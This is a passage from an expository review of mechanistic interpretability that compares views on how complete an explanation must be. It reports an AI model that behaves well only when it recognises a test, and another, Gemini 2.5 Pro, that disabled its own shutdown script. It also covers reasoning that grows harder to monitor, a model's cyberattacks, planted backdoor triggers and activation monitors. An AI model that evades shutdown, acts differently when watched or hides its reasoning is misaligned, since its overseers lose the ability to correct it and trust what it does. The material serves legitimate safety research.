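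Few kinds of disturbance had a large effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, but the product of the matrices had an effective rank of 6.7. This measure weights each direction by its share of the total squared amplification, so it can be much lower than the number of directions that pass through. If one direction were amplified tenfold and 100 others passed unchanged, the effective rank would be only 20. A disturbance outside the leading directions may therefore still have a small effect on the output, which may change the answer if two tokens have nearly equal scores.

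Fernando and Guitchounts also showed that training produced this narrowing. They repeated the calculation on an untrained copy of another model, OLMo 3 7B, with random weights. Its effective rank was 326, compared with about 42 after training. They interpret the narrowing as a limit on how many independent features a single run can carry from input to output, though a calculation about small disturbances can't establish that.

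Depth in a transformer is only partly like time. A worm's neurons presumably follow the same rules from one second to the next, at least while its internal state is constant, but each layer of a standard transformer has its own weights. One therefore cannot predict the model's long-run behaviour by applying a single rule repeatedly. The path through the layers may also leave out too much, since *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) reports that the movement from layer to layer does not by itself determine what the model is computing.

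### Generated text as input

When a transformer generates text, it does apply the same rule repeatedly, for thousands of steps in a long answer. We may therefore learn little about the final text from a circuit for one step, just as we learn little about the embryo at 30 hours from the rule for one gene.

*On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) proves that a model's output must eventually repeat if the model always picks the highest-scoring token and can read only a limited stretch of text. There are finitely many possible stretches, so one of them has to recur, and whatever followed it the first time will follow again. The number of possible stretches limits how long this can take, but that bound is useless in practice because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000 allow about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ stretches.

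Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, made much sharper predictions about a simplified loop. The prompt stays fixed, and a single further position receives a blend of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities:

x ← Σ_t p_t(x) e_t

Here e_t is the embedding of token t, and p_t(x) is the probability the model assigns to t when the current blend is x. Jones ran this loop in fifteen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Jones varied the temperature, which controls how evenly the probabilities are spread, and a fixed vector added to the residual stream. Depending on these settings, the loop either settled into repeating text or behaved chaotically, so that tiny differences grew.

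How much a small difference grows in one step depends on the inverse of the temperature, the network's sensitivity, and how widely the embeddings of the likely tokens are spread. Differences can grow when several tokens are likely, but they shrink when one token is far more likely than the rest, because there is then almost no spread.

Jones used these derivatives to predict how many passes the text makes near a repeating loop before moving on, when the setting is just past the point at which that loop disappears. Jones fixed every prediction before running the test, and in 42 of 48 cases the prediction was within one pass of the actual number. The six misses all concerned the same vanished loop. Jones thus predicted the behavior of a real trained transformer from its internals and then confirmed the prediction, which few circuit studies have done.

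In a second experiment, Jones tested the effect of rounding errors by running the same loops twice in the smallest model, changing only how the computer grouped its calculations. The text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops, but in only 7 of 192 repeating ones. Knowing the weights exactly may therefore not be enough to predict a specific long output if the prediction rounds numbers differently from the model. Jones stresses that ordinary generation, where the context grows and the model picks one token at a time, is a different system.

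Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, studied generation closer to ordinary use. They made small random changes to a prompt's embedding and let the model continue. The resulting paths separated in jumps but stayed within a bounded region. One would expect jumps when a small difference has no visible effect until it changes which token the model picks. They also examined the network's parts separately and found that attention and MLP layers enlarge disturbances, while normalisation and residual connections limit them. These results show that the wording is sensitive to small changes, but not that the final answer is, since two different chains of reasoning can reach the same conclusion.

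Errors can also lead to more errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) studied long runs of very simple steps, a task that *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes as looking up values in a dictionary and keeping a running sum. Models made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were still in the context, an effect called self-conditioning. Larger models showed the effect too, but letting the model reason before answering removed it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports that asking the model to check its own work did not fully fix the problem. Showing it only the most recent turns helped considerably, though this is possible only when the task doesn't depend on older ones.

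Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps until its first mistake and on 5% of steps after it. Over 100 steps it will make about 2.5 mistakes on average, but someone who had measured the error rate only on inputs without earlier mistakes would predict one. An account of a single step could in principle predict the correct average, because the earlier mistakes are part of the input, but only if it also holds for inputs that contain mistakes.

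Other loops feed a model's whole output back to it, for example to have it rewrite its own text repeatedly. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) describes earlier studies in which such loops converged, oscillated or kept exploring, and notes that text can get stuck once it starts repeating a template.

Researchers have not yet connected these patterns to circuits in much detail, partly because doing so takes so much computation. An attribution graph explains one token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would need 1,000 graphs and an explanation of how they fit together. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) says that fully tracing long chains of reasoning takes a lot of computation and that recent work still has this problem.

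### Causal roles and null models

Finding that a part matters is easier than finding out what it does. Hu and colleagues call these causal relevance and causal role, and use an experiment on mice to show how to get from the first to the second. While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, activity in a frontal motor area on both sides of the brain predicts the movement. Silencing one side disturbed its activity only briefly, but when researchers silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. Either experiment alone shows only that the area is involved, but together they show that each side can hold the plan and restore it in the other. Comparing single and joint ablations would also help with self-repair in language models, where ablating one head at a time can hide its function.

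Hu and colleagues also recommend looking for what stays the same when the details change. They cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant during training and across model sizes, although the attention heads implementing it changed. An account of the algorithm might therefore predict a larger model's behavior when a list of heads would not.

Null models are the other main idea that carries over to transformers. A null model is a system that lacks the mechanism in question but is otherwise similar, such as the rewired connectomes in the study of fly walking. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which standard methods showed a dead salmon's brain apparently responding to photographs of people. The paper's own example is BERT, a language model, with random weights. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations for 300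 film reviews could predict, to some extent, whether a review was positive. The random network had learned nothing about sentiment, but its activations still carried information about the words.

Interpretability researchers can easily make such controls by randomising the weights of a whole network or a single layer, or by using a checkpoint from early in training. Fernando and Guitchounts divided the dimensions of OLMo's residual stream into communities with correlated activity and found that these communities helped to explain how disturbances spread. This was also true at all 32 layers of an untrained copy of the model, so it reflects the architecture at least in part. Dimensions that link several communities showed no significant tendency to be amplified more than others at any layer of the untrained copy, but they did at 14 layers partway through training and at 24 by the end. Without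 the untrained copy, researchers could have attributed both findings to training.

A null model doesn't solve every problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes cases where many explanations fit the data from cases where the network really has several mechanisms, each sufficient on its own. Restricting the kinds of explanation one accepts helps in the first case, but the second needs more targeted interventions.

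*A Path Already Walked* proposes that researchers who make claims about a transformer as a network should state which parts they count as nodes, how they measure the links, which prompts they use, what null model they compare with and what behaviour the result should predict. For example, they could take attention heads as nodes and patching effects as links, then test whether the most connected heads form a rich club. The claim would fail if the pattern were no stronger than in the null model, or if it predicted behaviour no better than a simple count of components. The paper reports no experiments of its own.

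### Objections to the analogy

Many of neuroscience's methods exist to compensate for missing data, which isn't a problem in a transformer. Kinger and colleagues need an elaborate statistical procedure to estimate how one neuron's activity affects another's a moment later. In a transformer, software can calculate the corresponding derivatives directly, as Jones did and as Fernando and Guitchounts did, so estimating them statistically would be worse.

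Network measures can also mislead. Dvali, Seguin and colleagues report in *How a neural network's signaling relates to its structure* that many network features differ dramatically between the worm's wiring and its signals. A hub in a transformer's weights may therefore have no special influence. *A Path Already Walked* adds that some measures become trivial when attention connects nearly everything to everything, and that the choice of threshold or prompts can change the answer. It warns that a derivative describes only very small changes, so it can't replace an intervention.

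Slow progress in neuroscience is another reason for caution. Forty years after the first worm connectome, *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* still describes the relation between the animal's wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved. But much of that difficulty came from signals nobody could measure, and there is little reason to expect the same delay in transformers, where every signal can be recorded. The more useful methods to borrow, such as null models and paired interventions, don't require transformers to resemble brains. They address mistakes that anyone can make when studying a system that has many parts and more than one possible explanation for most of its behaviour.

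## How complete an account interpretability should aim for

Null models and paired interventions can expose a wrong account, but researchers still have to decide how much a right one should cover. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think this depends on what the account is for. A rough account is enough to steer a model crudely, but guaranteeing its behaviour requires a precise one. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision", and add that people must also agree on how to measure precision.

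### Understanding whole models, starting with small ones

Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers who trained the sparse transformers, wants to understand networks fully. Gao (2025) gives two reasons in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a statement of personal opinion. First, a model's behaviour often fits several hypotheses, such as that it is honest or that it is secretly pursuing its own goals. Gao compares studying behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives a sketchy and sometimes misleading picture. Programmers who switch to a proper debugger often find that several of their assumptions were wrong. Second, future AI systems will probably differ from current ones, so a safety method may stop working without warning if nobody knows why it works.

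Gao has no exact definition of full understanding but proposes two kinds of test. In one, researchers write down when each feature should be active, predict the activations from these descriptions alone, and run the model on the predicted values. In the other, they apply causal scrubbing to a circuit. In both tests, the model should perform as well as before. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests Gao and others can think of, so researchers use weaker ones. Gao thinks this leaves plenty of progress to measure, but also sees a bad incentive, because a more rigorous paper may report results that look no more impressive than older ones.

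The circuit for indirect object identification has 26 attention heads of 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in total. According to Gao, the sparse circuits explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. Gao hopes this approach could lead to an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and that studying it would show how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

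A commenter on Gao's post calls full understanding unattainable, because models absorb much of the world's detail and no person can understand it all. Taking one question at a time does not help, the commenter argues, because being certain of an answer requires ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that would invalidate it. The commenter thinks self-repair and negative heads make it hard even to get answers that are more reliable than those from other methods. The objection is a good one against certainty about large models, but it is weaker against the small models Gao proposes to start with.

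### Judging methods by their use

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. The team now chooses "proxy tasks", problems with today's models that resemble those it expects with future ones, and tries the simplest methods first.

Their main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction v in the model's activations that stood for being in a test. They then subtracted it as the model ran:

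h ← h − αv

Here h is the model's activation and α sets the strength of the change. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers understood little about how the model recognised tests. Sparse autoencoders (networks that split activations into features) did no better than this simple method. Subtracting v may have caused the misbehaviour rather than revealed it, if v also contained something related to misbehaviour. Nanda, Engels and colleagues doubt this but think it is important to check.

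In another case, the DeepMind team did not need to look inside the model. While solving maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested it was confused about which instruction mattered more. When the researchers stated that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues suspect that networks have some legible structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. They think interpretability has succeeded with the structure but made little progress on the heuristics, which they are willing to leave unexplained. They can't rule out that complete reverse-engineering would work with enough time, but they expect most researchers to achieve more by other means.

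In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic wrote that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, and that asking for practical results within ten years steers people away from such discoveries. Another participant replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues more specifically that methods that look inside a model have to compete with easier methods that do not, so research survives only if it wins this comparison, whether or not it adds to anyone's understanding. A proxy task can also mislead. The DeepMind team itself warns that a lie detector could score well by recognising open admissions and still miss strategic deception.

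### Anthropic's change of priorities

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI. He set the goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also hoped that looking inside models might make it possible to block all jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

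Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December, that Anthropic's team had shifted substantially away from its long-term aim of fully understanding models' mechanisms. The team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at different levels of abstraction. This does not contradict Amodei's goal, since researchers can detect a problem without explaining the whole model.

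One reason Lindsey gives is that written reasoning is becoming less useful as evidence. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has also had to investigate real misbehaviour, including cyberattacks on people and systems, and these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

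Anthropic's priorities are now closer to DeepMind's, but DeepMind's advice to start with simple methods, such as reading a model's written reasoning, is becoming less useful as written reasoning declines. The shutdown case was easy to resolve because Gemini's written reasoning showed its confusion. If a model didn't write out its reasoning, researchers would have to examine its activations much sooner.

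### Explanations for algorithms and proofs for limited domains

ARC also wants full explanations, but for an algorithm to use, so the limits of human memory don't matter. Such explanations could help estimate how likely a network is to fail in ways too rare to appear in any test. The strongest objection is that ARC has not yet produced one even for a trained network of 432 parameters, and its founder, Paul Christiano, thinks that finding the explanations will probably be much harder than training the networks.

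Another proposal is to seek certainty, but only about a limited set of inputs. It relies on formal methods, which engineers use to prove that software behaves correctly for every permitted input. For example, engineers can prove that particular routines in a web browser never misuse memory, even though nobody can prove that the browser will never crash. For a language model, researchers would define a set of inputs D, find the part of the model responsible for a fault, and edit it. They would then prove that the fault cannot occur on any input in D and that the edit does no other damage on those inputs.

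The strongest argument for this proposal is that an exhaustive search would expose self-repair. If a backup head can restore the fault on any input in D, the search will find that input. Researchers also wouldn't need to agree on one true circuit, as long as what they prove about their chosen circuit holds throughout D.

The main difficulty is scale. A verification program can check a network of ReLU neurons one pattern of active neurons at a time, since the calculation is linear within each pattern. But the 512 neurons in the modular addition network have 2⁵¹² possible patterns, or about 10¹⁵⁴. A program can rule out many of these in groups. Attention adds another difficulty because its softmax function is not made of linear pieces. Replacing attention with something easier to verify would help with new models but not with existing ones. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*,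 Nanda saw no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give robust guarantees.

A mathematician commenting on Gao's post asked whether researchers might explain a model on each of many small regions of input without explaining it as a whole. If the regions covered every relevant input, these explanations together could predict everything the model does. They would fall short of Gao's goal but could be enough for a guarantee.

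### The argument from size

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that people cannot grasp any adequate explanation of a very large model. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that fits in short-term memory might take up a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If such a short text could capture the model's behaviour, they reason, a much smaller model would probably have been enough. A summary would also lose the edge cases, where no simple rule works and dangers often arise.

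Some researchers recommend studying models the way meteorologists study the weather, without tracking every molecule. In representation engineering, for example, researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress those patterns.

The circuit for indirect object identification supports the point about edge cases, since it failed to reproduce most of GPT-2 small's mistakes. Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. After months of work, the researchers found a group of components involved in one task, but the components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

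The size argument assumes, however, that an explanation has to contain everything in the weights. Much of what a language model stores is presumably facts, and an explanation could describe how the model looks them up without listing them, just as one can explain how a library catalogue works without listing the books. One would still need the weights to find out what the model's answer is. So the argument rules out a paragraph that predicts every output by itself, but not a short description of the procedure to use alongside the weights.

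Williams and colleagues reject the related charge that mechanistic interpretability is reductionist, because mechanisms exist at many levels and the lower ones are no more real or important. On this view, a pattern across thousands of neurons can be part of a mechanism just as a single neuron can, and representation engineering may differ from circuit research mainly in the level it studies.

### Laws of learning

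Simon and colleagues expect a different kind of theory, which they call "learning mechanics". It would predict, from first principles, broad statistics of a network's training, internal representations, weights and performance. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect the two to support each other. The theory would deliberately leave out most details, because a theory as detailed as the network itself would be useless.

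Scaling laws, which are simple formulas for how a model's loss falls as developers add parameters, data or computation, are an existing example. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks by 10% each time the model doubles in size. After ten doublings, the model is about a thousand times larger, and 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of that part remains. Developers can calculate this before they train the larger model.

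A law of this kind can apply to networks that nobody has built yet, whereas a circuit describes an existing network. But Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions of the average case to guarantees about the worst case, so a law could be right about average performance and miss a rare failure. They also expect the theory to fail for many small or handcrafted networks. Circuit researchers have explained small networks best, so the two kinds of account may be hard to test against each other.

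### Whether people can grasp the explanations

Gao's goal depends on an assumption that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the principle of explanatory optimism. In its strong form, the assumption is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of networks that have learned to generalise, and in its weak form, that they can understand most of it. Both forms assume people have as much time as they need, good explanations, and tools to support their memory and thinking.

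The principle would be false if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", concepts that affect a network's output but that nobody could ever translate into human terms. A concept can be unfamiliar without being alien. For example, few people would add two numbers by turning them into angles, but anyone who knows some trigonometry can follow the method.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue that the principle is true, but ask others to state it precisely and then prove or refute it. The evidence so far hardly settles the matter. Researchers have mostly succeeded on tasks they chose because they looked simple. Where they have failed, their tools may be to blame, so the failures do not show that the networks use alien concepts. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in October 2026 on a post by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an AI start-up, which argued that networks may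 be more legible than people thought. Other researchers responded with both praise and scepticism.

Even if the weak form is true, it may not be enough for safety. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that "most" could mean the share of variance explained. People might then understand 99.9% of a model's behaviour, with every dangerous answer in the remaining 0.1%. ARC's approach and formal proofs don't depend on the principle in the same way, because an algorithm can use a concept that has no human name. But someone still has to specify which outputs are harmful.

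### One harmful answer under each standard

The positions demand different kinds of prediction, so different results would count against them.

| Position | Predictions it demands | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Full understanding | Internal activity, interventions, new inputs and failures | Changing supposedly irrelevant parts changes the output |
| Pragmatic | Whatever the task tests, often an intervention or a new input | The prediction is wrong, or a simpler method does as well |
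| ARC | Rates of behaviour, including failures, for no more computation than sampling | Larger errors than sampling with the same computation |
| Formal proof | Every output in a stated domain, including after an edit, without running every input | One counterexample in the domain |
| Representation engineering | Effects of interventions on broad traits, including on hostile inputs | The unwanted behaviour returns |
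| Laws of learning | Average performance on familiar inputs and broad internal statistics, before training | Measurements depart from the predicted law |

Suppose a company wants to be sure that its chatbot will never advise anyone to mix bleach with ammonia, which produces a toxic gas. It has tested a million conversations, and the chatbot has never given this advice. If the true rate is p, the probability of a million clean conversations is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. This is still 5% when p is about 3 in a million, so the company cannot confidently rule out a rate that high. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 300 dangerous answers.

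A law of learning might predict how the rate of such answers depends on the model's size and the number of warnings in its training data. The company could use this law to plan training, but it could not certify this particular model from an average across models.

Hendrycks and Hiscott would probably look for the model's representation of hazardous advice, suppress it, and then attack the model to see whether the advice returned. They would not need to know how the model produces the advice. But a series of failed attacks does not show that every attack will fail.

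Researchers who follow the pragmatic view could train the bad advice into copies of the model, each with a secret trigger, and see whether colleagues who don't know the triggers can find them. They would also repeat the company's tests while subtracting from the model's activations the direction that represents being in a test. If the model could still give the advice, they could add a monitor that reads its activations. A monitor that caught 99% of dangerous answers would reduce them from 300 a day to 3, so the company would still have to accept some risk. If the monitor also flagged one harmless answer in 1,000, it would raise about 100,000 false alarms a day.

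By Gao's standard, researchers would have to find every mechanism that can produce the advice and show that nothing else in the model affects it. A good average score would not be enough, because if the model gives the advice in 3 conversations in a million, a circuit that never gives it still matches the model in 99.9997% of conversations. Researchers would have to search for the prompts on which the two outputs differ.

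ARC would derive p from the weights and a description of the conversations people have with the chatbot. The company might accept an estimate of one in a trillion, or one dangerous answer in about 27 years. It would first want to check that the method gives accurate rates for answers common enough to count. Even then, the estimate would not cover someone who searches for a prompt that triggers the advice, because that person's prompts do not follow the usual distribution.

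A formal proof would cover such a person only if their prompt was in its domain, D. Suppose D contains every question of the form "Can I clean this surface with these two products?", with 50 surfaces and 200 products. That makes 50 × 200 × 200, or 2 million prompts. If the chatbot always picks its highest-scoring token, the company can run them all. If D instead contains every prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts, which is too many to run, so the company would need a proof. That proof wouldn't cover a prompt of 21 tokens. The company would also have to define the dangerous advice exactly. If it used a list of forbidden phrases, the model could still give the same advice in other words.
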